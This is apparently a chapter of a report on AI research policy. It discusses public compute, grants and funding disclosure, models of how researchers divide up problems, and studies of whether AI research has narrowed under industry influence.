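Free compute makes some research cheaper, but it doesn't help a student whose problem needs only a blackboard or interviews. If applicants can use it for anything, it will tend to attract people to topics that need many chips, and companies already work on many of those. A selection panel could instead reserve time for problems that companies neglect, but then the panel's rules would be what changed students' topics, rather than the free compute.

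A good reason to provide public compute is that many problems need more than one graphics chip but far fewer than a leading model does. Public compute won't let universities match companies, though. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* says that companies have more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities. If the government doubled what universities have, companies would still have more than 500 times as much.

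Other governments have also funded AI computing. Britain paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, and Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion for AI computing. The European Union has set up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers. These programmes also aim to help domestic companies compete, so their officials have little reason to favour problems that companies neglect.

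### Grants for unfashionable topics

Grants affect topics more directly. A public agency or foundation can set aside money for work outside popular areas, or offer fellowships that students can use on any problem. The British government's £59 million for mathematical proofs of AI safety is one attempt to fund such work. Another is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google so that researchers could work without technology companies' money. It started with $3.7 million from foundations, including MacArthur and Ford. Foundations also have preferences, and Gebru planned to look for other philanthropic money if the institute's research upset a foundation.

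Suppose a doctoral place costs $100,000 a year for five years, including tuition and overheads. The $100 million that the NSF announced in August 2026 for regional AI computing hubs would pay for 200 such places. If the places were reserved for neglected problems, and half of the students would otherwise have worked on popular topics, the money would move 100 people to neglected problems. The hubs would help many more researchers but might not change what any of them study.

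The funder still has to decide which topics are unfashionable for bad reasons. Reviewers who work on popular problems may not be good judges of this, and applicants can describe ordinary work as neglected. Unrestricted fellowships avoid both difficulties, but many students would freely choose to use them to study language models, which wouldn't make the field more varied.

American public money is small compared with what companies spend, even using an old figure for a single industrial lab.

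| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $3.7 million | Starting an independent institute |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Coordination and user support |
| NSF shared data systems | $83 million | Data infrastructure for science |
| NSF regional AI hubs | $100 million | Computing, data and training |
| Google's spending on DeepMind, 2019 | $1.5 billion | One AI company |
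| NSF research account, 2026 | $7.18 billion | All the sciences the NSF supports |

The NSF made awards for data systems in July and announced the hubs in August. The operations centre gets about $7 million a year, less than half a percent of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. The NSF's whole research account, which has to cover everything from biology to polar research, was less than five times the DeepMind figure.

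Over the past year, the NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that senators, unlike the House of Representatives, have proposed a modest increase for the agency for the 2027 financial year. In early December 2026, Congress had still not settled the matter, and the temporary funding law was due to expire on December 11.

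Even so, funding for AI is growing. In July the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, while the White House's senior science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge may help biologists who already use AI, and those who don't will have a new reason to start, much like the humanities scholars who rebranded themselves as AI ethics specialists.

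### Disclosure and limits on company ties

Abdalla and Abdalla recommend that every researcher post all past and present funding online. This would take little effort, and it would fill the gaps that weakened their own count. With complete records, someone could test whether professors change topics after they receive a grant.

Disclosure alone would probably change few research topics. An adviser who discloses a Google grant still has to do the work it funds. Disclosure would mainly help applicants, who could see who pays for a group's projects before joining it. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the ethicist Daniel Goldberg, who argues that cutting financial ties matters more than disclosing them.

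Supporters of this view would set the strictest rules for people who study technology's effects on society, who would work outside computer science departments and take no money from technology companies. Technical researchers could still accept it. This would protect research on companies' conduct, where the capture argument is most convincing. But it could separate ethicists from the engineers who understand the systems, and universities would have to replace the lost funding.

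They also suggest letting companies give money to departments or national funding bodies, but not to individual researchers. A professor would then have no particular company to please. Companies could still influence the subject, though. Amazon and the NSF once shared the cost of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, a subject Amazon had agreed to. If companies could not choose the subject, research topics might change more, but companies might also give less.

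Universities can also limit professors' outside jobs, as Princeton has done with its three-year terms. A stricter limit would ease the pressure on advisers' time and choice of topics, but it would not affect grants, internships or advisers' past employment, which produced many of the ties that Abdalla and Abdalla counted. It might also push some professors to leave, though direct support for researchers could help prevent that. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* recommends such support, along with public computing and data. Professors who stay because of better pay and equipment may keep working on language models, but their students would have a better chance of persuading them to supervise something else.

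## Why researchers crowd into the same problems

A funder who reserves fellowships for neglected problems assumes that researchers who follow their own interests will divide up the work badly. This isn't obvious, because a student who wants to be known for a discovery has a good reason to avoid a problem that three hundred people are already working on. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models to study how well this motive spreads researchers across problems, and when it fails to.

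### How ambition can spread researchers out

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, began with scientists who care only about the truth. Suppose chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models, and the photographs are more promising. Each chemist sensibly chooses the photographs, so nobody builds models. If only model-building would have worked, they never find the structure.

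Kitcher then imagined a neighbouring country of "ruthless egoists" who want the prize for solving the molecule. If a method works, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning:

chance of the prize = chance that the method works ÷ number of people using it

As more people take up the better method, each one's chance falls, and eventually someone does better by switching to the worse method.

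Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose there are 100 chemists. X-rays have at most a 50% chance of working and model-building at most 30%, and n people using a method reach a fraction 1 − e^(−0.1n) of its maximum. Following Kitcher, assume that the two methods can't both work, so their chances add up. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, they have a 50% chance of finding the structure. The prize-seekers settle at 63 on X-rays and 37 on models, for a 79.2% chance. The best possible split, 53 and 47, gives 79.5%.

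The result depends on the first few people who try a method being useful. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people are working on them. Suppose there are the same 100 chemists and the same maximum chances, but each method needs 20 people to reach its maximum. If everybody uses X-rays, each person has a 0.5% chance of the prize. On Kitcher's curve, someone who switched alone to building models would have only about a 0.22% chance, so nobody switches. If three people switched together, each would have about a 0.61% chance.

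Kitcher's remedy was for a laboratory director to change direction and take the graduate students along. This fits doctoral students fairly well, because one student can seldom start a new area alone, but an adviser with a group of eight can. The remedy only works if the adviser wants to change direction, and an adviser with a company grant or a second job at a company may not.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a similar case for the way scientists give credit. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and rivals who had nearly finished get none. Strevens argued that this helps to distribute researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how the rule might fail.

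Researchers can divide themselves poorly among problems when they don't know what everyone else is doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) pointed out that the scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models know how many people are on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal rewards, one of which needed more people. Each scientist could see only the choices of others within a certain distance.

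The scientists needed a radius of about 24 units to see everybody. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, a severe misallocation given how many people were available. Below 7 units, none worked on the harder project. In these simulations, each scientist's reward matched what they added to a project's chance of success, so the crowding came from poor information rather than a bad reward.

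AI researchers also have poor information about each other's work. A paper describes work done months earlier, and an industrial lab may publish nothing, so a team can get scooped without warning, as Yong's did.

### Ten students and two problems

Kitcher's chemists all wanted the same answer, but students also choose between questions of different importance. Suppose ten students can work on problem A, which is worth 10, or problem B, which is worth 4. Each student has a 0.3 chance of solving the chosen problem, independently of the others. A problem with n workers therefore goes unsolved with chance 0.7^n, and its workers share the expected credit equally:

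expected credit per worker = value × (1 − 0.7^n) ÷ n

| Students on A | Students on B | Credit for each on A | Credit for each on B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.97 | – | 9.72 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 10.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 11.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 11.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.47 | 0.76 | 11.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.66 | 0.67 | 11.65 |

If all ten students start on A, one gains by moving to B, because working there alone is worth 1.20. No one else moves, because a second student on B would get 1.02, less than the 1.07 available on A. The students settle with nine on A and one on B, for an expected total of 10.80, although six on A and four on B would produce 11.86. Sharing credit gets them about half of the possible improvement over everyone working on A.

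They stop too early because they compare their shares and ignore how much they add. The ninth student on A receives 1.07 but raises the expected total by only 0.17, since the other eight would probably have solved the problem anyway. The rest of that student's credit comes out of the other eight students' shares. A second student on B would add 0.84 to the expected total. Muldoon and Weisberg describe another scheme Strevens considered, rewarding scientists for exactly what they add, which would produce the best split in this example.

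A small side benefit is enough to draw even the one student on B to A. Suppose working on A also brings better job prospects, worth 0.3 to each student. The student on B would then get 1.27 by moving to A (0.97 in credit plus 0.3), compared with 1.20 for staying. All ten end up on A, and the expected total drops to 9.72.

The best split requires a much larger subsidy. Even without the side benefit, a funder would have to add about 0.55 to the credit of each of the four students on B to keep them there. With the side benefit, the subsidy per student rises to about 0.85, which is more than the credit they would get for the work.

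### What the economic models add

In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hopenhayn and Squintani show that this crowding is common in a much more general model. They assume a fixed number of researchers and a wide range of open problems. Each researcher who joins a problem raises the chance of solving it, but by less than the one before, and everyone working on it is equally likely to get the reward. They also assume that the reward equals the solution's full value to society, so the usual complaint that companies neglect whatever they can't sell doesn't apply.

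Researchers in this model still put too much effort into "hot" problems, the ones with the highest expected return for each person's work. A hot problem can be easy and only modestly valuable, so the model also predicts that researchers will crowd into easy problems. The bias disappears only when a newcomer takes the same proportion of the reward from colleagues on every problem.

To gauge the size of the loss, Hopenhayn and Squintani tried a distribution with many modest problems and a few very valuable ones. In the simplest version, where nobody moves to a new problem after finishing one, the best allocation was worth at most about 20% more than the one researchers chose for themselves. The figure comes from assumed distributions, not data on any actual field. In their model, the losses could be much larger when researchers move on to new problems.

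When researchers choose problems repeatedly, crowding can cause a loss that a single round of choices leaves out. Suppose there are two researchers, two periods, and two problems worth 3 and 1. In one period, a lone researcher solves a problem with chance 3/8, and a pair working on the same problem solves it with chance 1/2. The expected total value of the problems they solve is 2.55 if they split up at first and 2.50 if both start on the more valuable problem. But when one has chosen the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the lesser one, so both choose the valuable problem. Each hurries to get the reward, even though the problem would still be there in the next period if they left it unsolved.

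Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that patents don't reduce this crowding because they give people ownership of solutions, not of open problems. They suggest subsidising research that is less profitable or less likely to succeed, and they count academic tenure as an existing subsidy of this kind. This supports the case for reserving fellowships for neglected problems, provided that officials can tell which problems have too few researchers.

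The assumption that the number of researchers is fixed fits AI poorly, because the field has attracted many newcomers. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall let the number change in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (2022). In one of their examples, a vaccine is worth 10, and a drug for the same disease is worth 6 but is quicker to invent. Once either exists, the other is worth only half as much, so the total value is 13 if the vaccine is developed first and 11 if the drug is.

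Suppose a firm working on the drug is twice as likely to succeed in any given month as one working on the vaccine, and that firms don't mind waiting for their money. With two firms, both prefer to work on the vaccine. With four, each expects a payoff of 3.25 if all stay on the vaccine, but 3.35 if it alone switches to the drug. A firm with many rivals has little chance of winning the later prize, so it cares more about winning the first one. The same reasoning applies to students who choose a quick paper on a popular benchmark because they expect somebody else to publish the slower, better study before they could finish it.

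Bryan and colleagues then estimated the effect with data on drug companies' Covid-19 projects from January to June 2020. In the best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. But most of that gap disappeared when they assumed firms would earn the full social value of their inventions. In this case, racing mattered less than the fact that vaccines benefit many people who don't pay the inventor. If AI is similar, too few people work on neglected problems mainly because nobody can charge for the answers.

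An earlier model, in Bryan and Lemus's *The direction of innovation* (2017), explains why larger rewards may not fix the problem. Firms race toward easy, less valuable projects, and they also choose hard projects when they can keep more of the benefit. A patent or prize pays for what somebody invented. To correct the direction of research, policymakers would also have to consider inventions that people could have made but didn't, which would be difficult for a funding agency.

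The two approaches reach different conclusions about crowding. Hopenhayn and Squintani observe that in Bryan and Lemus's model, researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work. The best plan is then to put everyone on the most valuable project and afterwards move them all to the next one. Crowding on a valuable problem is wasteful only if researchers duplicate each other's work or can't easily switch to another problem afterwards.

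*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) gives another reason for neglect, which applies even when researchers don't crowd into the same problems. A scientist divides time between a technology that people use today, such as petrol engines, and an alternative that they may adopt later, such as electric motors. Improving today's technology pays immediately, but improving the alternative pays only if people switch to it before someone produces a better version. Later inventors may build on the scientist's early work, but the scientist earns nothing from their improvements.

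Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will switch to the alternative and a 50% chance that somebody will overtake the scientist's version first. Suppose also that each improvement raises quality by 20%, and that the chance of making one rises with the square root of the time spent. The scientist then gives the alternative about 4% of the available time, when 11% would be best for society. If faster progress raises the chance of being overtaken to 90%, the scientist's share falls to about 0.2%, even though the best share for society rises to 12%.

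Acemoglu's model fits companies better than academics. An inventor gets no royalties from a later invention that is different enough, but a scientist can collect citations from later work for decades. Newman found that the earliest papers on a new topic can collect a great many citations. However, those citations come too late for a student who needs a job in five years.

Acemoglu suggests that a mix of researchers with different skills, tastes and beliefs would be a partial remedy. Someone who enjoys an alternative, or is unusually optimistic about it, will work on it despite the poor reward. If this is right, universities should be wary of admitting only students who share the field's current enthusiasms.

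### Twenty company researchers

None of these models deals specifically with universities and industrial labs, but the earlier example can show how company researchers affect students' incentives. If 20 company researchers work on problem A, each with the same 0.3 chance of solving it, the problem has a 99.9% chance of being solved even if no student works on it.

If the only reward is a share of the credit, eight of the ten students choose B. Each of them expects 0.47 in credit, each of the two on A expects 0.45, and any student who switched would be worse off. The company researchers and students together produce an expected 13.77, close to the maximum of 13.88 they would produce if all ten students worked on B.

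If all ten students joined A instead, the expected total would be only 10.00. Together they would add less than 0.01 to what the company researchers could expect to achieve without them. Each would receive 0.33 in credit, while the first student to leave for B could expect 1.20. Keeping all ten on A would require a side benefit of about 0.87 each, more than two and a half times the credit.

Having to share credit for a discovery should, by itself, push students away from problems that companies staff heavily. The reasons students drift toward these problems must mainly be the other benefits of working on them, such as jobs, compute and extra citations. Citations are a separate benefit because, unlike the credit for one discovery, their number can grow as more people work on the problem.

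The students might also choose A because it is far more valuable than assumed here. To keep all ten students on A without any side benefit, it would have to be worth 36, nine times as much as B. Even then, the students would do more good on B, because the company researchers would almost certainly solve A without them. So students may choose a problem because it is important even when the field doesn't need them there.

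Unequal credit makes the puzzle harder. If fame affects credit in AI as it did in Hill and Stein's protein races, a student competing with a famous industrial lab can expect less than an equal share. That ought to make the student leave A sooner.

### Increasing returns and the hardware lottery

So far, each student on A has made it less attractive to the others. Many technologies instead become more attractive as people adopt them, because early users write software for them, train others to use them and give suppliers a reason to produce parts. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) reviews the economics of these increasing returns. An early accident can give one design a lead that its rivals can't overcome, even if they are better. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Another is the nuclear reactor, where early military demand favoured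 a water-cooled design that was less suitable for civilian use.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a similar argument about AI in 2020. According to Klinger and colleagues, she argued that researchers adopt an idea partly because suitable hardware, software and data happen to be available for it. She calls this a "hardware lottery". Deep learning, for example, had to wait for fast graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games.

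Deep learning's success then attracted investment in more data and better computing infrastructure, which made the method even more attractive. It is hard to say how much of deep learning's lead came from luck, because we can't observe how the past 40 years would have gone with different chips. The argument is strongest as a warning against dismissing rival methods too quickly, since one that does badly on today's hardware may be poorly suited to that hardware rather than a bad method.

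The effect on students is easier to calculate. In the earlier example with ten students, no company researchers and no side benefits, worse tools for B might cut each student's chance of success on it from 0.3 to 0.15. The first student to switch to B would then expect a credit of 0.60 rather than 1.20. Staying on A gives 0.97, so all ten work on A. Having four of them work on B would still be best, raising the expected total from 9.72 to 10.74, but none of them has a reason to go first.

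If 20 company researchers work on A, the gap in tools has to be much larger to have the same effect. A student's chance of success on B would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.08. Such a gap is possible in AI because some problems come with released models, datasets and automatic checkers, while others have none of these.

Public funders can therefore pay for better tools as well as paying people to work on neglected problems. A shared dataset or an automatic checker costs money once and raises everyone's chance of success afterwards. In the example with no company researchers, only one student would move to B if its tools were as good as A's, so funders would still need other incentives.

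### The cost of changing topic

In the examples so far, people move whenever another problem offers them more, but real researchers who move have to learn new methods, read a new literature and meet new colleagues. Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining may keep scientists from spreading out well across fields. Hopenhayn and Squintani include the effort of moving in their model and find that it makes crowding worse for everybody. When one team solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to start again somewhere else, and the more popular the problem was, the more people have to do this.

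The difficulty of changing topics also slows students' response to companies. Suppose the ten students were already on A when the 20 company researchers arrived, and that each student loses 0.3 by changing topic. Four of them leave for B. The fifth would gain only 0.28 by moving, which is less than the loss, so six remain. Without that loss, only two would have stayed. An observer who saw six students working alongside a large company team might conclude that the company had attracted them, when they were there first.

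Researchers who switch problems lose more the further they move. Yong recovered quickly from being scooped, but the new paper was on the same general subject. Moving from language models to robotics or the mathematics of learning would leave much more of a student's knowledge unused.

New students have the least to lose, so the easiest time to change what a field works on is when they first choose a topic. However, they usually make that choice with an adviser who may have spent fifteen years on the subject and has a laboratory full of equipment for it, so even a student who is free to change direction may join a group that is not.

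### Where the models fail

In the models, a problem is a single question with one answer, but a company team of three hundred people is probably working on dozens of questions. If no one on the team has looked at how well a model's safety rules work in Zulu, a student who tests this isn't really competing with three hundred people. In the example, the student is working on B, even though the paper will count as research on large language models. Yong's claim that hyped topics never get crowded depends partly on how many such questions there are, and models that divide the field into A and B can't be used to test it.

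The value of solving a problem can also depend on how people use the solution elsewhere. For example, anyone who valued U-Net only for its use in biology would have undervalued it. Solving one problem can also make another less valuable to solve, as with the vaccine and the drug.

In most of these models, each additional researcher on a problem adds less value than the one before. But researchers who work on the same problem also check each other's results, share code and suggest ideas. Hopenhayn and Squintani conjecture that their result would still hold if the first few people on a problem helped each other.

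A funder that ignores the benefits of working together could spread students too thinly. Suppose ten students have ten equally valuable problems to choose from, and each problem needs four people to reach its full chance of success. On Kitcher's curve, one person working alone achieves only about 16% of that chance. If each student takes a different problem, together they achieve the equivalent of 1.6 fully staffed problems. If they form groups of four, three and three, they achieve about 2.7. A funder with ten fellowships for neglected problems might therefore do better to place the students in three groups than to give each of them their own topic.

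The most serious weakness is that nobody knows how much each problem is worth. The worked example depends on A being worth 10 and B being worth 4. If B is worth only 1, a funder who moves four of the ten students there gets an expected total of 9.58, which is less than the 9.72 from leaving everyone on A. The models show that researchers can crowd too much even when they judge every problem's value correctly, but a funder who wants to correct this has to judge those values about as accurately.

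## Has AI research narrowed, and did companies cause it?

Economic models can explain why researchers might crowd into too few problems, but finding out whether AI researchers have done so takes data on what they publish. Critics who say the field has narrowed usually mean that it has lost thematic diversity, which depends on how many topics the research covers, how evenly papers are spread across them, and how different the topics are. A field can become more diverse in one of these ways and less diverse in another, so careful people can disagree about whether it has narrowed.

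### Two measures of diversity

A simple measure is the concentration index, which adds up the squares of the topics' shares:

concentration = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. The index is 1 if every paper is on one topic and 0.1 if the papers are split equally among ten, so a lower number means more diversity.

The concentration index ignores how different the topics are. The Rao-Stirling index includes the distance between topics, dᵢⱼ, which runs from 0 for topics that are practically the same to 1 for topics with nothing in common. Researchers can estimate it from how rarely two topics appear in the same paper. For each pair of topics, they multiply the two shares by the distance, and then they add up the results:

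Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Suppose a field has three topics: language models, image recognition and symbolic reasoning (an older approach in which programs follow explicit logical rules). Language models and image recognition rely on similar neural networks, so the distance between them is only 0.2, while each is 0.9 from symbolic reasoning. Over a few years, a tenth of the field's papers move from symbolic reasoning to image recognition.

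| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50% | 50% |
| Image recognition | 20% | 30% |
| Symbolic reasoning | 30% | 20% |
| Concentration index | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Rao-Stirling index | 0.209 | 0.174 |

The concentration index stays at 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38, because the three shares have only changed places. The Rao-Stirling index, counting each pair once, ends at (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.174. It drops by about 17% because researchers moved from a distant topic to one that resembles what half the field was already doing. This makes it the better index for the concern that the field depends too heavily on neural networks.

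Both indexes use shares, and a topic's share can fall while more people than ever work on it. If the field in the example grew from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000, the number of papers on symbolic reasoning would rise from 300 to 1,000 even as its share fell.

### The record up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure AI's thematic diversity. They downloaded 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted up to August 2020 on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. They picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary, then used a program to sort words into 750 topics based on which ones tended to occur in the same abstracts. They removed 193 topics that were too common or too hard to interpret, many of which were stock academic phrases.

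They then measured diversity with the concentration index and a closely related index, with the Rao-Stirling index, and with a third kind of measure, which the economist Martin Weitzman devised. Weitzman's measure arranges topics in a tree by similarity and adds up the lengths of the branches. It doesn't take into account how many papers each topic has, so a topic that has nearly disappeared can contribute as much as one that dominates the field. Klinger and colleagues calculated each kind of measure in three versions.

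By the measures that use shares, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. By Weitzman's measure, most of the growth came earlier. The early success of deep learning therefore coincided with more variety, probably because researchers were trying the new technique on many tasks. Diversity later levelled off even though the field was growing fast, with 60% of the AI papers appearing after 2018.

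Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, with a different program for finding topics, and with the same number of papers from each year. Diversity generally rose and then stagnated, and in some versions it declined. This is good evidence that diversity stopped growing, but weaker evidence that it fell.

The mix of topics also changed in ways that a single index can't capture. Symbolic techniques lost share and, to a lesser extent, so did statistical methods outside deep learning. Vision, language and security gained share, as did health, education and ethics, which critics of industry often describe as neglected. Klinger and colleagues also concede that some diversity may do no good, since academics who lack the skills or equipment to try a better method may keep working on an old topic instead.

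### Are companies narrower than universities?

Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that didn't, all from after 2015, and compared their diversity. Equal samples matter because a larger set of papers usually covers more topics. The company papers were less diverse on average by all nine versions of the measures.

This difference could arise even if each company's research were as broad as each university's. A few large firms, such as Google, Microsoft and IBM, write many of the company papers, while the other sample includes work from hundreds of universities with their own local interests. A fairer test would compare the breadth of a company's research with that of a university that publishes about as much.

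Klinger and colleagues ran this test on 188 organisations that had at least 75 AI papers. They measured each organisation's diversity in 2018, 2019 and 2020 and fitted an equation of this form:

diversity = constant + β × company + γ × log(number of papers) + year effect

"Company" is 1 for a company and 0 for any other organisation, so a negative β means companies' research is narrower than that of other organisations with the same output. They estimated β twice for each of the nine versions of the measures, once with a separate constant for each organisation and once without, giving 18 estimates.

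Of the 18 estimates, 15 were negative. To judge whether an estimate could easily be due to chance, researchers divide it by its standard error to get a t-value, and they usually look for one above 1.96 or below −1.96. Only five of the 18 estimates met this threshold, and all five came from the third version of each measure. The published table marks all 18 with at least one star for statistical significance, including one with a t-value of −0.15, so a reader who relied on the stars would be far too confident in the results.

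The separate constants are also a problem because a company stays a company for all three years, so the equation can't cleanly separate the effect of being a company on its diversity from the company's own constant. Of the nine estimates without these constants, two passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with t-values of −4.41 and −3.66. Company research as a whole covered a narrower range, but the evidence that a typical company's research is narrower than that of a university with similar output is fairly weak.

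Some universities were among the narrowest organisations, after allowing for output and type of organisation. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were in the same group as Google and Microsoft, while some smaller universities outside the United States were broader. The margins of error for individual organisations are too wide to rank departments reliably, but the estimates suggest that a student can't count on finding more variety by choosing a famous university over a company.

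The topics differed in more predictable ways. Companies published relatively more on recommendation systems, advertising, graphics chips and reinforcement learning. Academics published relatively more on medical scans, patient care, pandemics, law, ethics and autonomous driving. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, however, so papers aren't a complete guide to what they value. A company may publish little on a problem because it is keeping its work secret.

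In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) found a similar pattern in about 9,250 AI papers published with code. In samples of equal size, papers by academics alone covered more topics in each of the four areas studied. Papers with a company author also combined topics in more conventional ways. Mixed teams of academics and company staff looked more like company teams than academic ones. Houssard takes this as a sign that a single company author pulls a project toward industry's interests, but academics who already share those interests are also the most likely to join such a team.

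### What happens when companies pay

An author's employer and a paper's funder are often different. To measure funding directly, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, collected the funders that authors thanked in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with a company among those funders rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, about half the papers acknowledged public or non-profit funding instead.

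These figures are a lower limit, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder. Some papers in the unfunded group could also be company work, since a company researcher on salary may have no grant to acknowledge.

| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Other | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

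Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with other funding needed 893. An h-index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, which favors smaller groups.

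By median, which is a fairer comparison, company-funded papers got about twice as many citations as papers with other funding. Some of the gap probably comes from their subjects, since more than half of the company-funded papers were about language or vision, two popular areas. Gnewuch and Ruas also found a correlation of only 0.133 between funding and citations. Squaring that figure shows that funding accounts for just under 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they infer.

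Their title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded papers disproportionately cite one another. These papers did cite other company-funded work about two percentage points more than average. But papers with other funding and papers with no funding each had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group, so this is weak evidence that company-funded research is especially insular.

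The papers also differed little in what they cited. Company-funded papers sent 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. The work that company-funded papers cited was on average 4.79 years old, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months. Company-funded papers attract more attention, but they draw on much the same literature as other papers.

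### After ChatGPT

Both datasets end too early to capture most of the effects of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used titles and authors' keywords to assign topic labels to 80,814 papers from five major conferences, from 2017 to 2025. At ACL, the leading conference on language processing, papers labeled "large language models" rose from five in 2022 to 447 in 2025. The conference nearly tripled in size, but the topic's share still grew from 0.3% to 9.8%.

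If each paper counted toward only one topic, this change would raise the topic's contribution to ACL's concentration index about a thousandfold, from 0.000009 to nearly 0.01. The five largest topics at ACL took up a growing share of papers. The number of papers on several older tasks, such as correcting grammar and identifying which sense of a word a writer means, levelled off or declined. Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019.

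Across all five conferences, fewer than 340 papers a year had keywords containing "language model" up to 2022. In 2025, 3,720 did, almost a fifth of the total. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew nearly ninefold from 2017 to 2025, but the conferences grew about as fast, so the topic's share stayed close to 6%.

Labels can exaggerate the change. A researcher who once built a specialized translation system might now test a large language model on translation and describe the paper as research on large language models, even though the problem is the same. Khanbayov and Kurban observe something similar with the term "pre-trained language models", which peaked in 2021 before the newer label replaced it.

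The concentration index also depends on how finely papers are divided into topics. A single topic with 10% of all papers adds 0.01 to the index, but five topics with 2% each add only 0.002. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences into over 300 topics. It counts reasoning, the handling of long texts, and training on people's preferences as separate topics, each of which passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Safety and robustness grew fastest, while translation and methods for analysing networks were flat or falling.

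Both studies show that researchers have moved heavily toward language models. They don't show whether thematic diversity has fallen since 2020, because neither calculates a diversity index for the whole field, and language-model research has itself split into many topics. If language models count as one approach, the field looks much narrower, but if the work is classified by the questions researchers ask about the models, the field may have mostly changed its tools.

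Company research has also become harder to observe. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. If unusual work is the first thing companies stop publishing, their papers will look narrower even if their research hasn't narrowed.

### Shared benchmarks

A field can narrow without any change in its mix of topics if researchers test different ideas on the same few benchmarks. For example, the groups that reproduced DeepSeek-R1 built different training sets but mostly reported scores on the same school mathematics competition. If a benchmark measures only accuracy, a method gets no credit for needing little compute or being easy to explain, so its inventors may struggle to publish.

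In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) examined 17,783 papers published at three language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. They trained a program to find the names of methods, tools, datasets and evaluation metrics in the text. For each year, they counted how often each name appeared in papers by academics alone and in papers by company researchers alone, then calculated how similar the two sets of counts were.

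University and company papers became more alike over time, most quickly after 2018, when researchers adopted large models pre-trained on general text. The metrics were very similar throughout, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to standardisation. The datasets were similar in neighbouring years but changed more over longer periods. Some of the overall increase in similarity could come from the growing number of papers, since two small samples can look different by chance.

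Without common metrics, nobody can tell whether a student's method beats a company's. But these metrics can be risky, depending on who decides what counts as good performance. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies led on most benchmarks, so a student who accepts the usual ones often has to compete where companies are strongest. Klinger and colleagues suggest developing new ones that capture the strengths of alternative designs. Zhao and colleagues measured how much universities and companies share metrics and datasets, but not whether the field as a whole uses fewer of them.

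### Who is leading whom?

Companies' own share of AI papers explains little of the stagnation in the field's diversity. In Klinger and colleagues' data, companies made up only about a tenth of the organisations taking part in AI papers. The 15 most active companies appeared on about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019 and on fewer than a fifth in early 2020, so their share was level or falling while diversity stagnated. If companies caused the stagnation, they must have done so mainly by changing what academics work on.

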